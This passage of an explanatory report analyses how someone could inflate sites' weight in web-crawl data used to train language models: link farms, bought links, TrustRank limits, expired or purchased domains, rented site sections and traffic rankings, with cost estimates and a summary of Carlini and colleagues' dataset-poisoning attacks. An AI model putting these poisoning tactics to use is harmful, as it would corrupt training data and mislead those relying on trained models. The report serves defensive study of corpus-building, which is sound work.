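A small link farm might move a site past many others that depend on the same hub for their rank, because their scores are almost identical. It is hard to know how often this would work, because Common Crawl only estimates harmonic scores. The errors can be several per cent, while a farm of 100,000 sites raises a score of 25 million by only 0.4%.

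### Where the claim about spam comes from

Common Crawl has recommended harmonic centrality as a defence against spam since it published its first web graph. In May 2017 it said the resulting ranking had "less influence from spam". In his 2023 talk, Nagel called harmonic centrality more robust against link spam than PageRank and cited one source, a talk Paolo Boldi gave at the Russian search company Yandex in September 2013.

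Boldi's talk probably covered much of the same material as *Axioms for Centrality*, the paper he and Vigna finished that November, since the abstract in the talk's announcement begins with the same sentences as the paper's. According to Search Engine Journal, Boldi compared the two scores on the Hollywood graph, which connects actors who have appeared in the same film, and harmonic centrality identified the top names better. That is a reasonable test of whether a score finds important people, but the graph contains no link farms, so the test provides no evidence about spam.

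The closest thing to a measurement of what it takes to raise a link score comes from the spam cluster of October 2017. According to Common Crawl, link spam clusters made up possibly half or more of all hosts in the host graph at the time, but the spam domains it identified supplied less than 2% of the crawled pages. The crawler still took an average of 800 pages from each spam domain it visited, nearly six times the average of 138 for all domains in that crawl, so the ranking may have been less successful than the low share of spam pages suggests.

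Neither comparison shows what would have happened if PageRank had guided the crawl. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, although one would be fairly simple. A researcher could add simulated link farms and simulated links from hubs to a copy of the graph, recalculate both scores, and see how far the targets move. For now, the best support for Common Crawl's claim is the arithmetic above, which supports only half of the claim. Harmonic centrality resists link farms much better than PageRank does, but it is far easier to raise with one good link from a site that links to many others.

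### Getting the links counted

A farm site's links count only if the crawler fetches the page they are on. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina point out that linking from the target to the whole farm also lets a crawler that finds the target reach the rest. They add that search engines usually crawl every registered domain. Common Crawl is much more selective. In October 2017, it crawled 70,000 (23%) of the 300,000 spam domains it identified that year.

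At that rate, a farm of 100,000 domains would add about 23,000 points of harmonic centrality, and each domain that added to the score would have cost $43 instead of $10. The loss under PageRank is greater if the target links to every farm site, because the PageRank it passes to uncrawled sites never comes back. The multiplier falls from 3.6 to 1.2, and the guaranteed rank worsens from about 2,200 to about 28,000. Common Crawl builds each graph from three monthly crawls, which gives the farm more chances to appear. However, it said in 2017 that it would start to penalise pages from the spam domains it had found.

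Link farms cost less in a host graph than in a domain graph because one domain can supply several hosts, although the crawler limits the saving by crawling at most six subdomains of each unknown domain. A farm of 100,000 crawled hosts would need about 16,700 domains and cost $167,000, a sixth of the price in the domain graph. Badoni and colleagues calculated their link scores on a host graph, so developers who use such scores are relying on ones that are cheaper to inflate.

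It is also unclear whether links marked "nofollow" count in the web graph. Site owners add this label to tell search engines that they don't vouch for a link, and many add it automatically to links in readers' comments. Nagel says that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't use these links to find pages. But he also explained, in the thread started by Bertasi, that a separate program extracts the graph's links from pages the crawler has already fetched. That program could follow a different rule.

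The price of a good link depends heavily on whether nofollow links count. If they do, a comment on a central site raises the target's harmonic centrality as much as a link in one of the central site's articles, and comments are usually free. If they don't, a seeder has to persuade or pay someone who controls the central site.

### What a rise in rank costs

The cost of a PageRank farm follows from the bound used earlier. The table assumes 100 million domains, $10 per domain, and a crawler that visits the entire farm:

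| Farm domains | Registration cost | Lowest possible PageRank position | Gain in harmonic centrality, as a share of one hub link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000 | 2.2 million | 0.0004% |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | 218,000 | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | 21,800 | 0.04% |
| 100,000 | $1 million | 2,200 | 0.4% |

Reaching the top million takes at most 218 farm domains and $2,180. If the crawler visits only 23% of the farm domains, the figure rises to at least 930 domains and $9,300. These are upper limits that allow for an unlikely case, in which a million other domains all have exactly the target's score and no other domain has any score, so the real price is probably well below them. Hosting, page design and the seeder's time would add to it.

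The cost of raising a site's harmonic centrality depends on the price of a link from a central site, which is much harder to establish than the price of a domain. Published averages come mostly from surveys by companies that sell marketing software or services and benefit from an active link market. Surveys of asking prices also leave out sites that refuse to sell links, probably including many of the best-connected ones. Sellers price links by their expected effect on a site's Google ranking, which may have little to do with harmonic centrality. A survey average would therefore be a poor guide to what a seeder has to pay.

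A more useful question is how much a link would be worth. The two sites in the first section's example have 2,000 and 200 crawled pages, a gap close to the one between ranks 1 million and 50 million on the illustrative curve. Suppose a seeder publishes that many new pages on each site every month for a year, at one cent per page. With the same sampling weights as before, the well-ranked site contributes 7.2 million sampled tokens and costs $250 plus the price of the link. Getting the same number of tokens from poorly ranked domains takes sixty of them and costs $2,040.

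| Method | Cost for the year | Cost per thousand sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sixty poorly ranked domains | $2,040 | 28 cents |
| One domain and a $100 link | $350 | 5 cents |
| One domain and a $1,000 link | $1,250 | 17 cents |
| One domain and a $10,000 link | $10,250 | $1.42 |

The seeder saves money by buying the link if the link costs less than $1,790 for the year. The link prices in the table are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that one link is enough to reach the top million, which may not be true if the hub links to many domains.

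Most of the $1,790 comes from the developer's sampling weights. If the developer ignored link scores and the link affected only Common Crawl's budget, the seeder could replace the well-ranked site with ten poorly ranked ones, and the link would be worth buying only if it cost less than $90. Using link scores to decide how often to repeat a site's text therefore makes a good link about twenty times as valuable to a seeder.

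By the same reasoning, it makes little sense to buy a large link farm just to get more pages into the crawl. Under the 2022 limits, 100,000 unknown domains could together have up to 100 million addresses in a crawl, nearly three times as many as the highest-ranked domain on the web. A seeder who owned that many domains could put the planted text on them directly. The farm is worth its price only if a developer uses PageRank to weight the text.

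Prices may also rise as more buyers learn which links matter. Burns reports that search marketers already use the web graph to choose where to seek links and to check whether those links improve their place in the crawl. He expects harmonic centrality to become a standard feature of their tools. Ranks are relative, so if thousands of companies buy links from central sites, each link will raise its buyer's rank by less. But the same tools help seeders find central sites that charge little because they aren't well known.

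A seeder may not have to pay for links at all, since major news outlets have linked to the Pravda network's articles. Under harmonic centrality, one link from a central outlet could raise the network's rank more than a farm of a million domains would.

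## Spreading trust from hand-checked sites

A link farm raises its target's PageRank because the random surfer sometimes jumps to a site chosen at random, which can be a newly registered one. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) proposed a surfer who jumps only to sites that a person has checked. Trust starts at those sites and flows along links, so a farm of any size receives none if no trusted site links to it.

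### The formula and a small example

TrustRank is PageRank with one change:

T(x) = 0.15 × d(x) + 0.85 × Σ T(y)/out(y), summed over every site y that links to x

If people approve m starting sites, d(x) is 1/m for each of them and 0 for every other site. In plain PageRank, it is 1/n for all n sites. As in PageRank, a site divides 85% of its score among its outgoing links, so trust fades with distance. Gyöngyi and colleagues justify dividing the score by arguing that people choose links less carefully when they make many. They also observe that good sites seldom link to bad ones, and the method depends on this.

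Suppose S is the only checked site. It links to A and B, which both link back. A seeder owns a target and a farm of 1,000 sites, and the target and the farm link only to each other. Later, B adds a link to the target.

| Site | PageRank before B's link | TrustRank before | TrustRank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (checked) | 0.15% | 54.1% | 32.7% |
| A | 0.08% | 23.0% | 13.9% |
| B | 0.08% | 23.0% | 13.9% |
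| Target | 45.8% | 0 | 21.3% |
| Farm, in total | 53.9% | 0 | 18.1% |

Before B adds its link, the seeder's sites have nearly all the PageRank but no trust. Afterwards, the target has more trust than B. B passes on only 5.9%, but the loop between the target and its farm multiplies this by 3.6, as it does under PageRank. A farm of one site would have the same effect as a farm of 1,000.

### Distrust and spam mass

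Distrust can flow the other way. If good sites seldom link to bad ones, a site that links to a known bad site is probably bad too:

D(x) = 0.15 × b(x) + 0.85 × Σ D(y)/in(y), summed over every site y that x links to

Here b(x) divides the jumps equally among known bad sites, and in(y) is the number of sites that link to y. Once someone identifies the target of a link farm, distrust spreads from it back to every site in the farm.

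This is less useful against planted text. A site that carries propaganda and links to nothing receives no distrust unless someone lists it by name. Honest sites can also receive distrust, since this score penalises a site that links to a Pravda article to debunk it as much as one that treats the article as credible.

A third measure, spam mass, compares trust with PageRank. A site's PageRank is the sum of the contributions it receives from the surfer's jumps to each site, and its spam mass is the part that comes from jumps to spam sites. Nobody has a complete list of spam sites, so researchers usually estimate spam mass from known good sites. They scale up the contribution of those sites to represent all good sites, and count the rest of the PageRank of the site being measured as spam mass.

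In the example, all of the target's PageRank comes from jumps to the seeder's own sites, so its spam mass is 100% of its score. After B links to the target, the share is still 99.8%. Spam mass can therefore expose a large farm even when it has a real link. If a seeder bought one strong link and built no farm, the target would have very little spam mass.

### The 2003 experiment

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on all the pages that AltaVista, then a major search engine, had indexed by August 2003. They grouped these several billion pages into 31 million sites, roughly one per host.

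To find starting sites from which trust would spread widely, the team calculated PageRank with all the links reversed, which favours sites that link to many others. Many of the top results were spam sites that had copied a large web directory. The team took the top 25,000 sites and dropped those that no major directory listed, which left about 7,900. One author then examined the first 1,250 by hand and accepted 178. Each accepted site had to be free of spam and have an identifiable institution or company in charge of its content.

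For the test, the team sorted all sites by PageRank and split them into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score. The first group contained 86 sites and the last 5 million. The same author spent weeks checking 50 sites from each group and could classify 748 of the 1,000 as good (613) or spam (135).

Almost 20% of the sites in the second PageRank group were spam, as were half of those in the ninth and tenth. When the team sorted the sites by TrustRank into groups of the same sizes, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. TrustRank moved spam sites from the second PageRank group down by seven groups on average.

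Further down the ranking, TrustRank separated good sites from spam much less well. A cutoff after the tenth TrustRank group would have kept 55% of the good sites in the sample. Spam would have made up 14% of the sites kept, compared with 18% of the whole sample. By these figures, the cutoff would have kept about 55 of the 135 spam sites.

More than 13 million sites, over a third, had no inbound links and therefore no trust. Gyöngyi and colleagues considered this unimportant because a search engine would rank such sites low anyway. The lack of trust would matter more for a training corpus. In the WebGraphMix experiments, text from poorly connected hosts was at least as useful as text from central ones, and a TrustRank cutoff would remove much of it.

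The labels also measured spam, defined as intent to deceive search engines, rather than accuracy. A state news agency could have qualified as a starting site even if its reporting was inaccurate, because an identifiable institution is in charge of its content.

No developer seems to have reported using TrustRank to build a training corpus. RefinedWeb, FineWeb and Olmo 3 have no comparable step, and the link scores in the experiments covered earlier did not start from hand-checked sites. TrustRank is probably not too hard to compute, since a PageRank program needs only minor changes to calculate it, but its effect on a trained model is unknown.

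### Why a score needs starting points

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005), mentioned in the previous section, proves that no symmetric rule can withstand fake identities unless it is trivial, such as one that gives everyone the same score. A symmetric rule scores participants using only the pattern of links, regardless of who they are. PageRank and harmonic centrality are both symmetric.

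If an attacker copies the whole web, the copy of the top-ranked site has exactly the same position among the links as the original, so a rule with no chosen starting points ranks the two sites equal first. This argument doesn't apply to a rule that starts from hand-checked sites, because a copy of a university's website isn't on the list.

Starting from hand-checked sites doesn't solve the whole problem, because an attacker can benefit from fakes in more than one way. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) studies networks whose members do work for one another, such as file-sharing networks. It describes two standards from Cheng and Friedman: no fake should score higher than the attacker, and no fake should overtake anyone who previously ranked above the attacker.

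A maximum-flow score meets both. It treats each link as a pipe with a fixed capacity and scores a site by how much could flow to it from the starting point. If honest sites link only to the attacker's main site, all flow to a fake site must pass through the main site, so no fake can score higher than it. However, the rule calculates each score separately, so a thousand fakes can each score as much as the main site. Stannat and colleagues therefore count the total score of all the fakes, and maximum flow fails by that standard.

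The total is also what matters for a training corpus, since a seeder can publish on all thousand sites. TrustRank has the opposite strengths. A single fake can raise the target's own score through the loop described above, but the seeder's sites must share any trust that enters the group.

### The limit on what a fake group can receive

Take any group of fake sites that contains no starting site. Let I be the trust that honest sites direct at the group, which is T(y)/out(y) added up over every link from an honest site y. Let T(G) be the group's total trust. Adding up the formula for all the sites in the group removes the jump terms, because d is zero for each of them. Links within the group can at most return the trust it already has, so:

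T(G) ≤ 0.85 × (I + T(G))

T(G) ≤ 5.67 × I

The limit doesn't depend on the number of fake sites. In the example, B directs half of its 13.9% at the target, and 5.67 times that half is 39.4%, which is the total held by the target and its farm. The group reaches the limit because none of its links lead outside the group.

This limits the fake group's trust score, but the effect on its tokens depends on how the developer uses the score. If the developer makes each site's share of the training tokens proportional to its trust, the fake group's share can't exceed T(G). A cutoff gives much weaker protection. Suppose the developer keeps every site with at least the average trust in a graph of 100 million domains, and an honest site with 0.001% of all trust and 100 outgoing links adds a link to one fake site. If the fakes all link to one another, the link can lift 48 of them over the cutoff, and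 each can then publish as many pages as the crawler will fetch. A developer who uses a cutoff therefore also needs a limit on tokens per site.

With either method, a seeder has to collect links from legitimate sites instead of registering domains. Some of these links are free. Gyöngyi and colleagues mention spammers who post links on unmoderated message boards, and others who attract links by publishing useful pages, such as copies of software manuals, that contain hidden links to their spam.

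Unlike harmonic centrality, TrustRank gives almost no value to a link from a site that links to very many others. If a site links to a million other domains, each link passes on less than a millionth of its trust. Someone buying links would gain more from well-trusted sites that link to few others, but the owners of those sites may be harder to persuade.

### Choosing the starting sites

The people who choose the starting sites influence which parts of the web can earn trust easily. In the 2003 experiment, the author who checked the sites couldn't evaluate 43 of the 1,000 test sites, mainly East Asian ones, because they had no English translation. A checker with the same limits would leave such sites out of the starting set. The requirement for an identifiable institution also excludes most personal sites from that set, although they can still gain trust through links.

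*Topical TrustRank*, from 2006, addresses a related bias in TrustRank towards larger communities on the web. It divides the starting sites by topic, calculates a separate score from each set, and combines the scores. A developer could do the same by language. If 95 of 100 starting sites are in English and five are in Estonian, the Estonian sites get only 5% of the surfer's jumps, but they would get all of the jumps in a separate calculation for Estonian.

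Calculating trust separately for each language would be fairer to Estonian sites, but it would also help seeders who target Estonian. If there were 50 million English domains and 200,000 Estonian ones, the average Estonian domain would have 250 times as much trust as the average English one, and its links would pass on correspondingly more. A seeder would need far fewer links to reach a given share of the Estonian text. The Pravda network already publishes in many languages.

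The other main objection is that trusted sites sell links, or might start to once links affect training data. One reply is to use more starting sites, so that each matters less. Each of 178 sites receives 0.56% of the jumps, while each of 10,000 receives 0.01%. Finding 10,000 would mean checking about 70,000 sites at the 2003 experiment's acceptance rate, although existing expert ratings could supply some of the list. But if 2% of approved sites are willing to sell, those sites receive about 2% of the jumps regardless of the list's length. With a longer list, a seeder has to make more purchases for the same effect, which helps only if each purchase takes enough money or effort.

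Another reply is to rotate the starting sites by drawing a random selection from a larger pool for each training run. This helps less than it appears to, because TrustRank is linear in the starting distribution d. A site's average score over many draws is therefore exactly the score it would get if the developer used the whole pool at once. Rotation also adds as much uncertainty for honest sites as for the seeder.

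Random draws become more useful if the developer calculates several sets of scores and takes each site's median. Suppose each draw uses 100 starting sites from a pool of 1,000. A site that gets all its trust from one starting site scores zero in about nine draws out of ten, so its median is zero. A site that gets trust from many starting sites keeps most of its score. A seeder would therefore have to buy links in several unconnected parts of the web. However, a village museum whose only good link comes from its county council would also drop to zero.

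Capping the trust that any one link can pass on has a similar effect. With a cap of *c*, a group that has *a* honest links can hold at most 5.67 × *a* × *c* in trust, so the developer can decide roughly how many links a seeder needs. In the previous section's example, a high rank was worth at most $1,790 a year to the seeder. At a hypothetical $100 per link, a cap that made the seeder buy 18 links instead of one would make the purchase unprofitable. The cap would be much less effective against a seeder who gets links without paying, as the Pravda network has.

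## Buying or renting a site that is already trusted

A cap on the trust that one link can pass on makes a seeder collect many links, but the seeder can instead buy a site that already has them. Web graphs, reliability ratings, approved lists and crawl budgets all identify a site by its domain name, so the site keeps its standing when the name changes hands. Owners lease their names, and if one stops paying, anyone can register the name and take over its reputation. *Domain-Z*, by Lever, Walls and colleagues, calls this reputation residual trust. A seeder can also leave the owner in place and pay to publish on part of the site.

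### What a new owner inherits

| What carries over | Where it sits | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Inbound links | Other people's pages | Until those people change or delete the pages |
| Crawl rank | Common Crawl's graphs | As long as the links |
| Place on an approved list | The list | Until someone checks the entry again |
| Age | The registration record | Through a sale, but not through a lapse |
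| Wikipedia citations | The articles | Until an editor removes them |

A domain can keep its crawl rank through a period offline. After a registration expires, the registrar usually deletes the name within 45 days, and anyone can register it 35 days later. The crawler can't fetch the site's pages in the meantime, but the domain stays in Common Crawl's graphs as long as other sites link to it.

A domain keeps its place on a list after a sale because nobody tells the list's maintainers. Lever and colleagues note that harmless domains often stay on approved lists after a change of owner. Blocklists are also slow to catch up. Of the 238,279 domains in their data that malware contacted after they had expired, only 1.4% ever appeared on a public blocklist.

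In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026) measured how often records that depend on owning a domain remain after the ownership ends. Maven Central, a repository of Java software, checks only once that a publisher owns a domain, and the ownership behind 15% of its records has now ended. The figure is 24% for one method of linking domains to cryptocurrency wallets, which also checks only once. Website security certificates expire, and only 2.7% of those for new domains had outlasted the ownership. An approved list that nobody rechecks, such as the RealNews list of domains from 2019, is like Maven Central in that its entries stay after a domain changes hands.

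A domain can also keep receiving visitors after its owner lets it expire. In *Domains Do Change Their Spots*, Miramirkhani and colleagues registered 201 expired domains for $1,464.64, about $7 each, and received 651 million requests in four months. Many came from bots, but some came from people and software still looking for the old service, and this traffic did not always fade with time.

### Datasets that list addresses

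The best-known study of using expired domains to tamper with AI training data is *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). It examined datasets that consist of image addresses, most of them with captions. The maintainers don't distribute the images, for storage, privacy or copyright reasons, so each user downloads them from the original sites. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can therefore serve a different image to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

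The team looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres in May and August 2022, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. It then worked out how many images a buyer could control for $1,000 by starting with the domains that offered the most images per dollar. A selection of the results:

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images $1,000 could control |
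|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

Older datasets are generally more exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some of its domains had expired before its release. For LAION-400M or COYO-700M, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images, which is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M.

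To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six expired domains from each, served only error messages, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. It also simulated the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. After the team replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the trained model mislabeled 60% of the targeted pictures. In a similar test, a safety filter wrongly flagged 90% of the targeted harmless pictures. The team searched two datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

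Its main remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the image file. The maintainer publishes the hash with the address, and the user discards any file that doesn't match. Six datasets now publish hashes. This stops the attack completely but also discards many harmless images, because sites resize and recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a different image that matches it.

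The paper also describes an attack on Wikipedia. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic copies of the site, and the copying program saves articles in a predictable order. An edit made just before the program reaches an article can enter the copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have placed malicious edits in 6.5% of the English articles in a copy, though this estimate ignores bans and limits on editing speed. They suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in that time.

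### What carries over to stored text

Buying an expired domain can't change a text corpus that already exists, because Common Crawl stores each page as the crawler found it. A domain sold in 2026 still has its old pages in the 2019 archives. Carlini and colleagues report that 0.24% of RefinedWeb's data is on expired domains, but they presumably included RefinedWeb because it lists image addresses alongside its stored text.

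After someone buys a trusted site, later crawls give the new owner's pages the old owner's crawl budget. If the developer weights sites by reputation, the pages also get the old sampling rate. Hashes don't help, because a new page has no original to match. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted reference copy and no realistic limit on how much a page may change between visits.

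A new owner might also replace some of the old text by republishing an old article with one sentence changed. A rule like Olmo 3's, which keeps the newest of several near-copies, would then keep the changed version. Keeping the oldest copy would prevent this but would also discard honest corrections.

The Wikipedia attack works unchanged against language models, because their developers use the same periodic copies of Wikipedia. Using an old copy doesn't protect them if it already contains the bad edit.

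### How common the practice is, and what it costs

Between 2009 and 2015, Lever and colleagues found 27,758 domains that blocklists added only after the names had expired and changed hands. These made up 8.7% of the blocklisted domains they collected. There were 784 such cases from 2009 to 2012 and more than 9,000 in 2014 alone.

The market is now far larger. ITPro's *Expired domains are a goldmine for hackers* cites an estimate by the security company Infoblox that buyers re-registered about 65,000 expired domains a day in the first half of 2026, nearly one in five of all newly observed domains. Most of the buyers may well be harmless, but Infoblox's *$7 Million in Expired Domains Fuel a Streaming Empire* describes a criminal group, which it calls Sable Squirrel, that has more than 10,000 domains. They include a decade-old news site and the former site of a football club. Others once belonged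 to US government agencies, large companies and charities, according to Infoblox's *Sable Squirrel* (2026). The group uses its domains for illegal sports streaming, gambling and malware.

Seven million dollars for 10,000 domains averages $700 each. The expired ones probably cost more than that, because the group also registers cheap lookalike names. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* notes that the total is an extrapolation. Professional buyers had passed over the $7 names in So and colleagues' experiment.

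In the earlier example, a high rank saved a seeder up to $1,790 a year if the developer used link scores for both crawling and sampling, but only $90 if the developer used them for crawling alone. A $700 domain with a similar rank would therefore pay for itself in the first year only if developers sampled by link score. Unlike a single purchased link, the domain might also come with a place on an approved list and some Wikipedia citations.

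### News sites refilled with machine-written text

Some buyers acquire a working publication before its domain name expires. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, Dupré and Christian (2026) investigated Brown Brothers Media, which bought established sites about subjects such as space travel, parenting and business. The company filled them with AI-generated articles, many thousands a month by the reporters' count, and said in 2025 that its network had passed 50 million page views a month. It began deleting large amounts of material when the reporters asked questions. Dupré and Christian's *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026) reports that it later stopped publishing, at least for a time. Deleting the articles doesn't remove them from any Common Crawl archive that had already collected them.

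A famous name can be enough to make a domain worth reusing. In *Someone Has Brought Cambridge Analytica Back as a Zombie Slop Farm*, Dupré (2026) found AI-generated articles at CambridgeAnalytica.org, which bears the name of the defunct political consultancy.

Authors' names can lend credibility too. *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?* (Deck, 2026) describes how Billy Penn, a Philadelphia outlet, investigated several local news sites. On one of them, centraljersey.com, the author pages of at least three journalists listed stories they had not written. Billy Penn suspects that AI was used, but this is harder to establish than the false bylines.

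Brown Brothers Media wanted readers from Google and other platforms, and none of this reporting suggests that anyone was trying to influence language models. But a seeder could use the same method, and a developer using an approved list would treat the articles the same way whatever their purpose.

### Renting part of a site

A publisher can also let an outside company fill a section or subdomain of its site, often with coupons or product reviews. Indicator reports that one supplier had apparently produced between 10,000 and 90,000 reviews for more than 150 publishers. Search Engine Journal points to USA Today's large collection of coupon pages.

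Scoring whole domains makes renting more attractive, because a subdomain rented from a newspaper gets the newspaper's full score. Scoring each host separately would give the subdomain its own score, but a rented section at an address such as example.com/reviews would still share the newspaper's score.

Google's rules are the best evidence that buying and renting site reputations are widespread. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced policies against expired domain abuse and site reputation abuse, which it listed among "bad practices we've seen grow in popularity". Expired domain abuse means buying an expired domain name and using it mainly to push worthless content up the search rankings. According to Practical Ecommerce, Google's examples include casinos on former school domains and medical products on former non-profit domains. Site reputation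 abuse means publishing third-party pages on an established site to exploit its ranking.

Google began enforcing the site reputation policy in May 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Report Spam Tool Adds Site Reputation & Expired Domains Abuse* (2024), and Search Engine Roundtable later reported that enforcement reached Europe in January 2025. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warns publishers that moving penalised content to another subdomain or folder of the same site doesn't solve the problem and may bring broader penalties. These announcements show that the practices were common enough to need rules, but they don't include counts.

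Developers can't rely on Google's penalties to clean their training data. A publisher can satisfy Google by adding a "noindex" label to a page, which keeps the page out of search results but leaves it on the web, where other crawlers may still collect it.

### Noticing a change of owner

The simplest test compares a domain's registration date with its oldest page in Common Crawl. If the archive has pages from 2014 but the registration dates from 2024, someone registered the name again after it lapsed. The test misses names sold before they lapse, probably including most of those bought by Brown Brothers Media. It would also flag many honest sites. ThaiCERT's *Threat Actors Found Buying Expired Domains to Use as Infrastructure for Cyberattacks* puts the share of re-registered names at 24.5% for .com. Sable Squirrel's entire collection of domains equals less than four hours of re-registrations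 at the 2026 rate.

Looking up the dates also takes time. When Lever and colleagues wrote, many registries allowed fewer than 1,000 queries a day from one machine. Checking 100 million domains at 1,000 a day would take 274 years, but checking only the 100,000 that get the most weight would take 100 days.

Domain age is a poor substitute for this test. A score that rewards age, as CRED-1's does, gives an old domain that has been bought an advantage over a legitimate new one. Counting age from the latest registration removes the advantage for domains that lapsed, but not for those sold while still registered.

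Lever and colleagues instead looked for signs of ownership changes in technical records. Their algorithm, Alembic, compares a domain's server addresses, number of lookups and administrative records before and after each date, and ranks the dates by how much changed. They tested it on domains with 17,838 known ownership changes, but had enough data to evaluate only 25.5% of them. A site that moves to a new hosting company can look as if it has been sold, while a buyer of a whole business can keep its servers and change nothing. Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues (2026) later built EchoLoc, which searches a large security company's live lookup data for malicious re-registered domains.

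A test that is too sensitive to changes in content produces even more false alarms. Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M's images at its release in November 2021 with those they downloaded the following April. At least one image had changed on 4.1 million of the 5.6 million domains, or 73%. They examined a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. Topics change less often than images, but a test for topic changes can still flag a company that rebrands, and it would miss a buyer who keeps writing about space travel. A sudden jump in the number of articles would be a better sign of a content farm, but a test for that would also flag a newspaper that had just put its old issues online and miss a seeder who added a few planted articles a week.

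### Resetting a reputation

Every test makes mistakes, so the harm done by a false alarm matters. Blocking every site that appears to have changed owners would remove many honest newspapers. Because Common Crawl's archives are dated, a developer could use a milder rule that keeps the old weight for pages crawled before the change and treats later pages as coming from an unknown site until someone reviews it. If a newspaper with ten years of pages changed owners a year ago, it would lose its extra weight on roughly a tenth of its text.

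Link scores are harder to reset, because the old links remain in every new graph. A developer could compare monthly graphs and count only links that first appeared after the sale. This would also discard the links a newspaper earned over decades, even if its new owner is honest.

A buyer can also inherit a bad reputation. Lever and colleagues describe a film company that bought a domain to promote a film in 2013, but Facebook blocked it because a previous owner had used it for spam. Clearing a domain's record after each sale would have helped the company, but would also let a seeder clear a blocked domain by selling it to a friend. A developer could reset good reputations automatically and bad ones only after a review, though some innocent buyers would stay blocked while they waited.

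A simpler remedy for approved lists is to make every entry expire unless someone renews it. Valapu and colleagues found that certificate issuers had cancelled only 4.3% of the certificates that were still valid after their domains changed owners, so most stayed valid until they expired. But whoever renews an entry has to look at the site again, because a reviewer who only confirms that the domain still works will also approve a site that has a new owner.

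None of these tests detects renting, because the owner, the registration and usually the servers stay the same. Google penalises rented sections through manual actions, which rely on human reviewers. A developer could also have people review the few thousand sites with the most weight, or could limit how much text any one section of a site can contribute.

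## Rankings of sites by traffic

A site bought for its links may have few readers left, and some planted sites also have little traffic, as the Pravda network's sites did at first. A developer might therefore prefer to weight sites by how many people visit them. Several companies publish free rankings of popular sites, but none can measure all of the web's traffic, so each relies on a sample or on a substitute such as links.

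### What each list counts

| List | What it counts | Where the data comes from | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa (closed) | Visitors and page views | A browser extension, plus sites that paid for direct measurement | 1 million |
| Cisco Umbrella | Internet addresses that look up a name | Cisco's name servers, with a claimed 65 million users | 1 million |
| Majestic | Networks that host a site linking to the target | A crawl covering 120 days | 1 million |
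| Cloudflare Radar | Estimated users, based on name lookups | Cloudflare's name servers | 1 million, in bands below the top 100 |
| Chrome UX Report (CrUX) | Completed page loads | Chrome users who share their browsing data | About 18 million in June 2023, in bands |
| Tranco | An average of other lists | Umbrella, Majestic, Radar, CrUX and Farsight | 1 million |

Before a device can open a site, it looks up the site's numerical address on a name server. Umbrella, Radar and Farsight count these lookups, which also come from apps and automated programs. Majestic counts links instead of traffic. It counts each block of 256 internet addresses once, however many linking sites the block hosts, so a link farm on a single server counts as one link.

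Alexa was the standard list for years, but its panel was small. The company claimed millions of users, but Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues (2019) found in *Tranco* that only one extension reported to it, with about 570,000 users on Chrome. Amazon, Alexa's owner, closed the service in May 2022, though the downloadable list kept updating until August 2023, according to Tranco's *Methodology*.

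### How well the lists match real traffic

Ruth, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Toppling Top Lists*, checked the lists against the logs of Cloudflare, which delivers pages for about a fifth of the sites in Alexa's top million. They took the Cloudflare customers on each list and compared them with the same number of Cloudflare's busiest sites. Their measure of overlap, the Jaccard index, divides the number of sites in both sets by the number in either. Because the two sets are equally large, it converts easily into the share of sites they have in common:

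| List | Jaccard index | Share in common |
|---|---|---|
| CrUX | 0.23–0.43 | 37–60% |
| Umbrella | 0.17–0.29 | 29–45% |
| Alexa | 0.13–0.19 | 23–32% |
| Majestic | 0.13–0.15 | 23–26% |

The ranges cover seven ways of measuring popularity from the logs, such as counting all requests or only distinct visitors. CrUX agreed with these measures at least as well as some of them agreed with each other, so it did about as well as an outside list could. Tranco, which then combined Alexa, Umbrella and Majestic, scored between those lists. It has since replaced Alexa with CrUX, Radar and Farsight, which probably made it more accurate.

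The errors favour some kinds of site over others. Among Cloudflare's 100,000 busiest sites, the odds of appearing in Tranco were 17.6 times as high for government sites as for other sites, but less than half as high for adult and gambling sites. In CrUX, adult and gambling sites had better odds than average. A developer looking for useful text might therefore do better with Tranco, even though CrUX is more accurate.

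### What it costs to fake a rank

In 2018 Le Pochat and colleagues tried to get their own test domains onto four lists. Alexa was the easiest. One forged page view could put a domain in the top million the next day, although only about 20% of attempts succeeded. One domain reached rank 370,461 with twelve page views, and the team estimated that 1,000 would be enough for rank 10,000. They also forged visits to a site enrolled in Alexa's paid measurement service, which started at $19.99 a month. The site reached rank 28,798, and Alexa's report described the traffic as entirely real.

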